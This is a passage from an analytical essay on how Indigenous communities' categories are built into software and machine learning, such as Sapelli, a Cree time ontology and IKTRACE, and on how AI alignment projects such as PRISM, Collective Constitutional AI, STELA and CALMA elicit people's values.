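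Christie also advised against building Yolngu categories such as clan and totem into software. A database in the Yolngu community of Galiwin'ku was said to capture how Yolngu people think about nature in 42 levels, and Christie counts it among many such attempts that had very little success. The Yolngu work out how things are related by talking, and often by disagreeing, so a fixed scheme would preserve one version of relationships that people are still debating.

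Christie meant TAMI for small collections that belong to one person or family and whose users mostly know what is in them. This suited the Yolngu, many of whom disliked the idea of one database for the whole community because they did not want to be responsible for other people's material. But TAMI's flexibility had a drawback, because a program can't count or gather all the pictures of one plant unless people have described them consistently. Nor could a developer train an ordinary classifier on files that nobody has labelled. In 2006 TAMI was still a concept with a demonstration version, and Christie reports no test of it with users.

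### Shared records need some structure

Other projects have accepted more structure. Milingimbi Art's *Djalkiri Wäŋa* describes a Yolngu database that links artworks and photographs by design, clan and kinship, which is close to what Christie had warned against. The database also lets people add their own stories to a record and correct what earlier researchers wrote. Artists already use it to find historic works from their family lines. This is the organisation's own description, but it suggests that fixed relations may do less harm when Yolngu people can add to the records and dispute them.

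Christie later worked on a public archive too, described in *Shoehorning complex metadata in the Living Archive of Aboriginal Languages*. Bow, Christie and Devlin admit there that fitting so many kinds of text and language into a searchable repository took "a great deal of shoehorning", and that they put some decisions in a growing "too-hard basket". In *Exploring the applicability of the Semantic Web*, Corn and Patrick consider an approach nearly opposite to TAMI's, using ontology files that state how records are related in a form computers can read, so that a search can follow the links. TAMI does without that kind of search to avoid deciding the relations in advance.

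Libraries need shared headings so that readers can find books that someone else catalogued. Some Indigenous librarians have therefore written their own. In the 1970s Brian Deer, a Mohawk librarian in Canada, devised a classification that arranges books about First Nations by geography instead of alphabetically, so that books about neighbouring nations are shelved near each other. New Zealand's Māori Subject Headings give cataloguers terms in Māori to add to a record alongside the standard English ones. A book can have several headings, so neither set has to replace the other, but using both takes extra cataloguing work.

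### Time on a Cree map

Mapping software contains assumptions about what a place is and how time passes. A geospatial ontology defines the kinds of things that can appear in map data, partly so that different databases can exchange that data. Conventional ontologies mostly treat time as linear and geographic features as objects that persist through it.

In *The Geospatial Web, Geospatial Ontologies, and Eastern Cree Conceptualizations*, Reid (2019) developed an alternative with the Cree Nation of Wemindji in northern Quebec. In an article that forms one chapter of the thesis, Reid and the geographer Renee Sieber argue that supposedly universal ontologies can contribute to the assimilation of Indigenous peoples. They object that conventional ontologies separate physical things from mental ones and put a thing's class ahead of its relationships. They also object to built-in assumptions about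 what can act, which leave little room for natural phenomena to be agents.

Reid interviewed people in Wemindji, modelled their concepts of time and then checked the interpretation with community members. In the resulting ontology, time repeats in a cycle and has agency, places depend on time, and geographic entities are processes with stages. For example, people might cross a river on the ice in winter and by boat in summer. Conventional software would probably store one permanent river and attach dates to its condition, while a process-based map could treat the frozen and open rivers as stages of something that returns each year.

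Cree participants supplied the concepts, but Reid put them into a form a computer can use. A whole chapter of the thesis is about whether an outside expert who formalises an Indigenous ontology may end up recolonising it. Checking the interpretation with the community reduces the risk, but people who do not work with formal models find it harder to check the model itself. A better test might be whether a map program built on the model lets them record what they want.

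### Choosing pictures in the Congo Basin

Sapelli, a picture-based program for recording things in the field, has been used much more than TAMI. It grew out of work that the anthropologist Jerome Lewis began in 2005 with the Mbendjele, hunter-gatherers in northern Congo-Brazzaville, most of whom do not read. A logging company wanted a sustainability certificate, which required it to respect local people's resources. The Mbendjele used a handheld device with pictures instead of text to map the resources they valued, and the company removed those resources from its cutting schedule.

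Vitos, Stevens and colleagues report in *Making local knowledge matter* that in 2010 the president and the secretary of the Mbendjele association asked Lewis for a similar tool to record commercial poaching. The Mbendjele therefore chose the subject, but they were not alone in influencing the categories. They and Lewis visited a conservation manager who helped organise patrols by "eco-guards", the government's hunting wardens, and discussed what the guards would need to know to arrest poachers. The answers included camps, traps and dead animals. Lewis then sketched icons until the participants were satisfied that the set covered everything.

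It made sense to ask the guards' side, because a report that guards could not use would not stop a poacher. But the guards were also part of the complaint. Vitos and colleagues report that poachers bribed guards, who often turned on the Mbendjele instead, sometimes violently. A list based only on what guards need as evidence would have no category for violence by guards. The version that Baka communities use in Cameroon lets people document violence and abuse, and the Baka drew most of its icons themselves, according to Mongabay's *In Cameroon, forest mapping app helps Baka protect biodiversity* (2025).

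Sapelli shows its categories as a branching menu. The user taps a broad category, then narrower ones until the right item appears, and the phone saves the choice with its location. In spring 2013, the developers tested it for six weeks in eight Congolese villages and camps. They introduced it to 276 people, and 138 took part in mapping exercises.

Stevens, Vitos and colleagues report in *Taking Participatory Citizen Science to Extremes* that most people easily recognised the icons, but many had trouble with the hierarchy. They found it hard to move forwards and backwards through the levels, and deeper menus seemed to cause more trouble. They also tended to take category icons literally. They would have taken a picture of an apple, for example, to mean apples rather than fruit in general. When the researchers explained that such an icon stood for a whole category, people wanted it to show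 more of the category's members, which would not fit on a small screen. A syringe worked much better as a sign for medicinal plants, perhaps because no one would mistake it for a particular plant.

Stevens and colleagues suggest that a lack of schooling might explain the difficulty, citing research that links limited education to trouble with abstraction and categorisation. The studies of folk classification give some reason to doubt this, since many peoples group plants and animals under broader kinds without schooling. Menu users also have to guess where the designer put an item before they can see it. In a separate experiment in Bangalore, non-literate phone users found items faster and more accurately in a list of 40, spread over seven pages, than in a menu four levels deep. Both explanations fit that result, since people can use a plain list without thinking in abstract categories or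 guessing how someone else sorted the items.

Small error rates compound in a deep menu. If a user picks the right branch 90% of the time at each level and never goes back, a three-level menu gives the right record 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. With six levels, the figure falls to 53%. Each mistake would enter the data as an observation of the wrong thing.

The formal tests went worse than the mapping had. Participants were often slow and inaccurate, but the tests were strange to them. They found individual testing rude, onlookers kept trying to help, and nobody had received more than three hours of training. A later study, *Supporting collaboration with non-literate forest communities in the congo-basin*, reports that redesigning the interface raised participants' accuracy from about 75% towards 95%. That is a large improvement in how well people could use the icons provided, but it doesn't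 show whether those icons covered what people wanted to record.

A related prototype, *Tap and Map*, replaces the menu with physical cards, one for each category. Each card has an icon and an embedded chip. Someone who finds a medicinal tree touches the medicinal card to the phone. Users can see all the categories by spreading out the cards, but several hundred would be hard to carry through a forest.

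By 2021 the Sapelli group had worked on more than 20 projects in 12 countries. *Using Sapelli in the Field* (Moustard, Haklay and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that deals with several of the early problems. Community members, or sometimes researchers, draw pictures on paper or on the ground. The researchers hold up each picture, ask what it means, and use it only once people consistently give the intended answer. They also discuss how to group items, such as whether spent cartridges belong in the same category as poachers' campfires. Then they go out with the users, note anything people wanted to record but could not find in the menu, and revise it until the users are satisfied.

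The Venezuelan annotators had no such way to report a missing label. The Sapelli method still has weak points. If people give different answers for a picture, the researchers treat it as a bad picture, but people might also disagree about the category. Building a Sapelli project takes basic computer skills, so a community will often depend on the research team for later changes. The community owns the data and can have it deleted, but participants could not see their records on a map straight after collecting them. They found this very frustrating, and it made mistakes harder to notice.

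### Relabelling photographs

With all of these tools, a person looks at the tree or the trap and chooses the category. Machine learning is harder because the model itself has to apply the categories to things that the knowledge holders have never seen.

In September 2021 Intelligent Voices of Wisdom (IVOW), a consultancy that works on cultural bias in AI, invited Native Americans to a workshop to relabel images connected with their cultures. *Native Processing*, a short article based on a New York Times story, gives two examples.

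| Image | Classifier's labels | Participants' labels |
|---|---|---|
| A bundle of ceremonial sage | "ice cream" | "sacred" |
| Navajo children separated from their parents | "crowd", "audience" | "genocide", "tragedy" |

The classifier mislabeled the bundle of sage as "ice cream." Someone could have corrected the label to "sage" without any new idea of what kinds of things exist, although "sage" would still have left out why the bundle was important. The label "crowd" was more or less true of the photograph of the children, but the participants added their own words about what had happened to the children, which a stranger might not be able to see in the picture.

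This makes the new labels valuable in an archive but hard to use as training data. An image classifier trained on many such photographs could learn to attach "genocide" to old pictures of children standing in rows, including ordinary school photographs. To use the label correctly, a model would need information about where the picture came from. A developer could store that history with the photograph, or give the model the caption as well as the image.

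The article reports no retraining and no test of whether the new labels improved a model. IVOW also built a database of recipes from Iran, East Timor, Samoa and several North American peoples, with stories about the recipes' origins. A chatbot answers a request for a Cherokee recipe with the recipe and a story that people wrote in advance. This keeps the food connected to its history but limits the chatbot to what is in the database.

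### Māori speech and Kakadu's floodplains

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that labels its own recordings, has had more control over its technology. In speech recognition, the label on a recording is usually a transcript, so the people who prepare the transcripts decide which spellings are correct and whose pronunciation the system should recognise. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues (2024) objected that the popular multilingual benchmarks contained errors in grammar and spelling, poor pronunciation and material with little relevance to Māori speakers, and built their own benchmark for the language.

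Control over the test matters because a model that has learned good Māori could lose marks on a benchmark with bad spelling. A developer who relied on that benchmark would choose a worse model. Most of the other projects changed the categories people use to record things and involved no model test.

In Kakadu National Park, in northern Australia, Bininj traditional owners and Indigenous rangers worked with scientists and Microsoft on a system that analyses drone photographs. It tracks magpie geese and para grass, an introduced weed that crowds out the plants the geese depend on. Rangers and ecologists can agree fairly easily on how to identify both. The traditional owners' knowledge matters more for deciding which places to watch and what a healthy floodplain should look like, since an accurate count of geese does not determine either.

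### Nine domains from Cambridge Bay

The most detailed recent account of a community's categories in a machine learning system comes from the Canadian Arctic. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds and sorts passages about Indigenous knowledge in research papers and reports. The team built it to learn how researchers write about this knowledge, and so that Inuit communities can eventually check how others have represented them.

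The researchers, at Carleton University in Ottawa, had worked with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, an Inuit organisation in Nunavut, for more than a decade. In January 2024 they held a four-day workshop in Cambridge Bay on muskoxen and genetics. Muskoxen are important to Inuit culture and livelihoods there, so both sides could use them as a concrete subject for discussing broader ideas. The partners developed a taxonomy with nine domains through the workshop and calls that continued until December 2025.

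| Domain | Example terms |
|---|---|
| Knowledge holders and communities | Elders; Inuit Circumpolar Council |
| Governance and sovereignty | Inuit laws; food sovereignty |
| Indigenous knowledge systems | Inuktitut; spirituality |
| Land, environment and resources | harvesting; wildlife management |
| Food systems and sovereignty | country food; safe butchering practices |
| Health and well-being | traditional medicines; contaminants |
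| Cultural materials and practices | ulu handle; drumming |
| Research and collaboration | co-management; genomics monitoring |
| Socio-cultural concepts | respect; seasonality |

Azin and colleagues say that Inuit partners defined the terms within their own system of knowledge, and connect this to ontological self-determination. The taxonomy includes things an outside developer would probably have missed, such as safe butchering as part of food and respect as a concept in its own right. It also lets categories overlap, placing food sovereignty under both governance and food.

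Other parts look more like headings from a research programme. "Research and collaboration" is a natural category for people who deal with a steady stream of visiting scientists, but the scientists could equally have suggested it, and the paper does not separate the partners' proposals from the researchers'. Inuit partners had also named preserving Inuinnaqtun, their endangered dialect, as one of their main priorities, along with credit for Elders who coin new terms. But the domain names and most of the published examples are in English.

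### From nine domains to 41 labels

The team applied its software to 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, published between 1990 and 2023 and totalling about 31,000 pages. Many came from a government programme on contaminants in traditional foods. The researchers defined a separate set of working labels for each of three search methods, rather than using the nine domains directly as labels. They describe these working labels as aligned with the taxonomy.

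| Method | Working labels | Results found | What reviewers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names and terms | 20 | More than 100,000 | One expert accepted 94.87% of the items reviewed |
| Finding similar sentences | 11 | More than 6,500 | Three experts judged 65% of 105 passages correctly categorised and 78% useful |
| Filling in fields with a language model | 10 | More than 64,000 | A preliminary look found some invented or wrongly attributed relationships |

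To find names and terms, the team used GLiNER, a model that can search for a category from its label alone, without labelled examples. This helps with a community's categories because it avoids the need for examples, whose shortage kept Indigenous research out of Dimensions. The model must still have learned what the label means, which is easier for "organisation" than for a concept that English texts rarely describe.

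An expert who works closely with Indigenous partners reviewed 20% of the annotated items and accepted 94.87% of them. That rate is high, but it covers only what the model found, so it could have been the same even if the model had missed half the knowledge holders named in the documents. Because only one person reviewed the items, it is also unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

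The search for similar sentences was more ambitious, with 11 categories that included whether a text presents Indigenous people as active contributors or passive subjects, and whether it focuses on their strengths or their deficits. These categories addressed a concern of the partners, who had asked for control over how others position them in writing. But the researchers had to turn that concern into labels and choose the words that represented each one.

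For each category, the software converted a set of "seed" terms into lists of numbers and averaged them into a prototype, p. It then compared every sentence, s, with the prototype:

similarity = (s · p) / (|s| × |p|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The software kept sentences with a similarity above 0.5.

Averaging can drop a rarer meaning, as a majority vote does. In this invented example, each list has only two numbers. A category has three seed terms: two about hunting, both at (1, 0), and one about drumming, at (0, 1). Their average is (0.67, 0.33). A sentence about hunting, at (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.89 to that average, so the software keeps it. A sentence about drumming, at (0, 1), has a similarity of only 0.45, so the software drops it, even though drumming helped define the category. How much this matters in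 IKTRACE depends on how similar its seed terms' lists are, and related terms usually have fairly similar lists. Comparing each sentence with every seed term separately would avoid the problem but would probably let in more irrelevant sentences.

Two professors and a PhD student who work closely with Indigenous communities each reviewed 35 of these matches. They judged 68 of the 105 passages correctly categorised and 82 useful to communities, so at least 14 were useful despite being in the wrong category. If the 105 were a simple random sample, the true rate of correct categories could plausibly be from about 56% to 74%. The rate for all 6,500 matches might fall outside this range, because the team made sure to include at least three passages from each category.

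The gap between 94.87% and 65% is not surprising. Names of people, places and organisations are close to the bottleneck categories that people with different aims all recognise. Judging whether a sentence portrays a community as passive takes interpretation, and readers may apply different standards. The model was therefore most reliable on the categories that needed the least Inuit input.

Language-model extraction shows most clearly how the labels moved away from the taxonomy. Its ten fields were Indigenous group, organisation, person, language, traditional territory, Inuit law, socio-ecology, traditional knowledge, conservation location and conservation strategy. Two fields concern conservation, which is not a separate domain in the taxonomy, while the taxonomy's domains of food, health and cultural materials have no fields of their own. A passage about safe butchering could perhaps go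 under "traditional knowledge", along with all other traditional knowledge.

Preparing the documents also removed some information. The team deleted acknowledgements to concentrate on the main text, but researchers often use them to describe how much a community contributed. The reviewers later asked for more explicit recognition of that contribution for each source document. For the names-and-terms search, the software also ignored blocks of text under 45 words. This is a sensible way to avoid stray headings, but it could exclude a brief quotation from an Elder.

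Azin and colleagues acknowledge the largest gap in their work, which is that only researchers have checked the passages so far. Community members will review them in the next phase. The paper nevertheless describes its results as showing "strong community relevance", when it measured whether researchers with close ties to communities expect the passages to be useful. Those researchers' judgment is valuable, but people in Cambridge Bay may find some of the passages useless, or may object to anyone collecting them at all.

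The team stores its results as a network of linked concepts and documents, which can connect Inuit and academic ideas without requiring exact equivalents. It has promising plans to let community members assess and annotate the results directly, and it hopes that AI systems will eventually defer to sources a community has approved. The project uses public literature and deliberately leaves out sacred and undocumented knowledge. This protects that knowledge but limits the system to organising what researchers have already written down.

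### Where the categories gave way

On the four questions, the better-documented projects compare as follows.

| Project | Who named the categories | Who could change them | Who checked the results | What the project measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMI | Each user | Each user, at any time | The owners of the files | Nothing reported |
| Sapelli | Communities, researchers and sometimes outside agencies | Communities, usually with a researcher's help | Users and researchers | How accurately people used the icons |
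| Cree ontology of time | Cree participants, with Reid writing the model | Reid, in consultation with the community | Community members | Whether they accepted Reid's interpretation |
| IVOW workshop | Native American participants | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing reported |
| IKTRACE | Inuit partners and researchers for the domains, researchers for the working labels | Researchers, with community tools planned | Researchers | How many results the reviewers accepted |

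Communities had the most influence when people were discussing what to record. They usually lost influence later, when someone had to put their categories into a form that a program could apply or outsiders could act on. In Sapelli, this happened when the categories went into a menu and when they had to serve as evidence for the eco-guards. In Wemindji, it was a risk when Reid turned interviews into a formal model. In IKTRACE, it happened when researchers replaced nine domains with 41 working labels. TAMI avoided this step by leaving classification to its users, so it could not classify anything for them.

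Each of these compromises seems reasonable by itself. The eco-guards did need evidence, and software can't search for "respect" until someone explains how to recognise it in a sentence. But the later choices look technical, so project teams tend to make them after the workshops have ended. Sapelli's developers avoided this best, because they took the working menu back into the forest and asked what was missing. In IKTRACE, the equivalent would be to show Inuit partners the ten extraction fields before running the software and ask about the lack of a field for food.

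The evidence is also biased, because most of these accounts come from the people who built the tools, and projects that failed early are less likely to be written up. Several of the projects began after researchers and a community had spent years building trust, so a company that is new to a community and working to a deadline might get much worse results from the same methods.

A developer would most want to see the same photographs or documents sorted once with the community's categories and once with a developer's, with the community judging which result served it better. None of the five projects in the table reports doing this. IVOW's two pairs of labels come closest, but they are illustrations, and nobody tested what a model would do with them. The projects do show that communities can set workable categories, and that doing so can bring in things outsiders would have left out. They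 can't show how much better the resulting tools are, or whether a conscientious developer with a good list could have done nearly as well for less money.

IKTRACE could answer part of the question with fairly little extra work. The paper contrasts its taxonomy with the Environment Ontology, a standard vocabulary for environments that experts developed by committee. The team could run the same 417 documents through both and have Inuit reviewers judge the results without knowing which taxonomy produced them. The same reviewers could also check the entities that the expert accepted, which would show how closely the judgments of a researcher who knows a community well match the community's own.

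## What goes wrong when people are asked about their values in categories they do not share?

Developers who ask people what values a chatbot should follow will probably hear "respect", which was also one of the Inuit partners' categories in IKTRACE. Nearly everyone will agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but one person may mean that it should use an elder's title and another that it should treat everyone as an equal.

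*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) points out that people differ in which values they consider relevant, how they interpret them and how they rank them. Questionnaires capture differences in ranking better than the other two. If two people understand "respect" differently, their scores for it aren't comparable, and if a value is missing from the form, respondents can't rank it.

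AI researchers often don't specify what they mean by values or whose values they mean. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say which group's values they meant. The 79% figure is rough, because pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper had defined values. All 94 papers cite at least one of four influential works on training models with human feedback or similar methods, so the figures describe that tradition better than the whole field.

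### Four ways of asking

The commonest method is a pairwise choice. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then look for a score, s, for each answer that best predicts the choices, often with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. People don't have to name a value when they choose, but the developer assumes that the two answers differ in the respect that matters to them. The choice also doesn't record their reasons. Someone who prefers the answer that withholds a healer's recipe may care about the healers' rule, or may just like short answers.

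A developer can instead ask people to rate answers on named criteria. Many developers use "helpful, honest and harmless", which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. According to *Desired behaviors*, the researchers chose these words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what they wanted from an aligned AI. The article calls this reasoning circular. OpenAI later replaced honesty with truthfulness, and DeepMind replaced it with correctness. A person can be honest and still say something false, so even three companies with much in common were asking for slightly different things. A developer who asks for ratings relies on raters sharing its concepts as soon as they read the name of a criterion.

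Votes on written principles depend on shared concepts both when people read a principle and when a model or a grader applies it. Interviews and group discussions let people use their own words, so the difficulty comes later, when someone turns what they said into a rule.

### Free text and fixed sliders

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues combined these methods in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose what to talk about, described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

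The researchers wrote the other scales, which asked everyone how important qualities such as factuality, fluency, creativity and safety were. People largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of an AI reflecting their values averaged 54, and answers varied widely. A middling score could mean that someone cares only a little, does not want a machine to have values, or isn't sure what the question means. There was also a box for other qualities, which 332 people (22%) filled in.

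Kirk and colleagues let people describe their religion and ethnicity in their own words, because no preset list could cover every culture. They then sorted the descriptions into broader groups for statistical analysis. This is a reasonable compromise, since other researchers can regroup the answers if they have the original wording.

PRISM's freedom was limited because everyone took part in English and the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which left little room to explain an unfamiliar idea. Researchers still rely on the dataset. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on adapting models to individual users, used it because few others have the necessary features.

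### A vote favours broad wording

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults for rules that an AI chatbot should follow. Participants could write rules as well as vote on them, and they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by the principles Anthropic already used. In pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. The researchers also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. After removing duplicates and statements that were off topic, offensive or too unclear to understand, they had 275 left.

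To choose among these statements, Huang and colleagues used the votes to divide participants into two opinion groups. They estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement, then multiplied the two shares to get its score. The table shows this calculation for two invented statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be respectful | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
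| The AI should use an elder's title | 40% | 95% | 0.38 |

The cut-off was about 0.72, so the first statement would pass and the second would fail. The method protects a group from principles it dislikes, as intended. But it cannot keep a principle that only one group holds, and it favours wording that groups can interpret differently.

The statement "The AI should always do the right thing" had broad support. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, doubt that two people who vote for a statement like that necessarily share a value.

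The researchers also had to reword the principles to suit the training method, changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model then applied this instruction to pairs of its own answers, so how the model applied the word "respectful" mattered more than what the voters meant by it. The finished model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well at mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it followed the public's principles. They also did not ask the voters whether it behaved as they had meant.

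### An interviewer with a theory

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to remove the vagueness by asking which criteria people pay attention to when they make a choice. They define a value as a set of these criteria that matter to the person for their own sake. "Honesty" can then refer to several values, because one person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to how a listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

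They tested the method on 500 Americans. Each participant picked one of the researchers' three questions, which were about abortion, a disobedient child and the weapons used in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and discussed with GPT-4 how a chatbot should respond. GPT-4 summarised the person's criteria on a "values card", which the person could edit. GPT-4 also wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether these characters had become wiser. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links between them.

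Participants liked the process, with 97% ending up with a card and 89.1% feeling well represented. The cards are also much clearer than a one-word value. But GPT-4's instructions contained a theory of what values are. If someone stated a rule, the chatbot could ask what good the rule was meant to enable. That is a fair question for someone who sees rules as means to an end, but a person who obeys a rule because a god or an ancestor gave it might have no answer, or might invent one to be polite.

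As an example, the paper compares the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with a more specific value, helping a person find people with more wisdom and life experience. A believer may obey a young priest who has little of either. The second version is easier to apply to a chatbot's answer, but it replaces religious authority with experience.

The stories were also slanted, because the researchers had GPT-4 present each change of values as a plausible gain in wisdom before asking participants whether it was one. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can affect the method.

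### When people supply the words

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four communities in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech suggested themes, a language model generated conversations on them, and the researchers picked six to ten for each session. Participants discussed with one another whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate, and the researchers turned their comments into 38 rules. Other experts then checked the rules against what participants had said.

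In one conversation, the chatbot told a user from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry meant they were "no longer considered underprivileged" and so couldn't get a scholarship. A participant objected that such a reply could discourage someone from going to university. Comments like this led to rules against making assumptions about users. Three focus groups' versions of such a rule became one rule in the final set, which made the set tidier but could have hidden differences between the groups' reasons.

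The researchers coded about 21% of STELA's rules as concerning impartiality. None of the published rules for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2 concerned it. The participants may well care more about impartiality than developers do, but the choice of conversations probably contributed to the difference, since many of their themes were stereotypes about the participants' communities.

In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticise STELA for using themes set in advance. STELA's researchers did ask each community in the first session what the themes had missed, and used the answers in the second. In the CALMA pilot, two groups, students at MIT and professionals from India, chatted freely with an AI history tutor, labelled its replies in their own words, grouped the labels and discussed them.

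Both groups often used the label "bias", but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group was thinking more about race and how the tutor framed cultures. A developer who counted identical labels would have found agreement, but the groups' discussions and examples showed the difference.

CALMA comes closest to letting people set their own categories, but its participants still needed some direction. Early in the pilot, they wrote labels such as "summary" and "introduction". Their labels focused more on values after the researchers improved the training, so the researchers influenced what counted as a value even without giving them a list. The groups were also too unrepresentative to show what Indians or Americans in general would say.

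### When a majority decides which values count

Open discussions are hard to run for a whole country. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, used a survey to create training data on the values of Sri Lankan society. They compiled 51 candidate values from international survey questions and from values that language models generated as especially relevant to Sri Lanka. They offered the survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and 205 people answered. The researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed.

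They chose a simple majority because a stricter threshold could have removed values that vary between regions, religions and ethnic groups. But a majority rule can still drop a value that nearly everyone in a minority holds, just as it removed the Iban names from the photographs of trees.

A language model then assigned each news article one main value from the 40 and turned the articles into about 150,000 training examples. The examples are in English and Sinhala but not Tamil, although people could take the survey in Tamil. Training on them improved the scores of Qwen models. As with the plant classifier, the test used the same list as the training data, so it couldn't detect a missing value. Muthugala and colleagues state that their 40 values are not a complete catalogue.

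| Project | People asked | Who wrote what they responded to | Who wrote the final categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Language models, answering participants' own messages | Researchers, with free text alongside |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Other participants, plus 21 statements from researchers | Participants, with researchers merging and rewording |
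| STELA | 44 people in four US communities | A language model, using experts' themes | Researchers |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Researchers for the questions, GPT-4 for the stories | GPT-4, with participants' edits |
| CALMA | Two pilot groups | A language model, in participants' own conversations | Participants |
| LKValues | 205 Sri Lankans | Researchers, using global surveys and models' suggestions | Researchers, keeping what a majority endorsed |

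### Inferring values from behaviour

Developers can also skip the questions and infer people's values from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out which rewards would explain the behaviour:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

R stands for a possible set of rewards, meaning how much the person values each outcome. The program calculates how likely the behaviour would be under each R, usually on the assumption that the person understands the situation the way the program represents it.

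Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that this assumption can lead the program to misjudge the values of a person whose concepts differ from its own. If a person stands in a bike lane without knowing what one is, the program may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

In another of their examples, Alice can buy coffee at a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but Alice may not know it is unlocked. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know that the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows will infer with certainty that she prefers the restaurant. But she would go there in three of the four equally likely cases, and in one of those three she prefers the bakery,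 so the chance that she prefers the bakery is one in three.

Rane and colleagues' remedy is to estimate both things together:

P(R, T | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T) × P(R, T)

Here T is the person's own understanding of how the situation works. If Alice later goes to the bakery when the way is clearly open, the program can infer that she preferred it all along and hadn't known about the building.

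The researchers tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with "notches" that a walker could pass through. Some walkers treated the blocks as solid. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but could reach it in only one maze without using a notch. The standard program confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the program that considered both rewards and concepts correctly inferred pink. The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people. The hardest case was answered correctly by 70% of them, and each of the others by 98% or 99%.

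The experiment shows that the error can happen and that people can often avoid it. But the researchers had told participants about notches, warned them that walkers might overlook them, and built both ways of seeing the maze into the better program. Someone studying an unfamiliar community has no list of the possible ways of seeing, and the program can't assign any probability to one that its developer left out. Overlooking a notch is also a mistake about the maze, unlike a Maya farmer's classification of soil by its drainage.

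"Prerequisite" may be slightly too strong. The better program learned the walker's concepts and preferences at the same time, so a developer doesn't have to finish learning the concepts first, but still has to allow that they may differ.

### A place that is worth keeping only whole

Category differences can distort values even when everyone agrees on the facts. Imagine a community that values certain places, each with a spring that people must be able to visit. A place has value 1 if both its water and people's access to it are kept, and 0 otherwise. The community has a single category for a place that is whole. A developer has two separate categories, water and access, and assumes that their values add up:

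value = a + b × water + c × access

Water and access each equal 1 if kept and 0 if not. The developer fits the model to the four possible cases by least squares, which minimizes the total squared error. The best fit has a = −0.25 and b = c = 0.5.

| Water kept | Access kept | True value | Model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |

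The model assigns each half a value of 0.5 over no protection. Suppose a planner has ten unprotected places and can afford either to save the water at all ten or to save both water and access at four. The model scores the first plan at 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second at 4 × 1 = 4, so it recommends the first. But the true values are 0 and 4, so the planner would spend the whole budget and save nothing the community values.

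Asking more people would not help, because the best fit would be the same even if a thousand people valued each of the four cases correctly. Asking how important water and access are on separate scales could make the problem harder to notice, since people would rightly give both the top score. Adding a term for water and access together solves the problem and fits all four cases perfectly, but a developer has to suspect that the two belong together. Someone from the community could explain that in a sentence. A rubric that awards separate points for each quality of an answer has the same weakness.

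### Refusing to name a price

Smart and colleagues trace AI researchers' reliance on preferences to economics. They found some form of utility maximisation in 87% of the papers they read. Environmental economists had already had problems with this approach. To value a wetland that nobody sells, they often ask people how much they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. Some people refuse to name a price, or answer zero even though they clearly care about the place. Economists call these protest responses and often leave them out of the analysis.

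Suppose 100 people answer such a survey. Sixty would pay $20, 10 don't care and say zero, and 30 refuse to put a price on the wetland. Leaving out the refusals gives an average of about $17, while counting them as zero gives $12. Either way, a reader who sees only the average can't tell that 30 people rejected the question.

People refuse to put a price on a place for different reasons. Some think the polluter should pay, some don't trust whoever would collect the money, and others don't regard the place as something to trade. Ludwig and El-Hani note that people's assumptions about what exists are intertwined with their values, including the responsibilities they see between humans and other beings. For example, a person who considers a river a relative may find it strange to price it.

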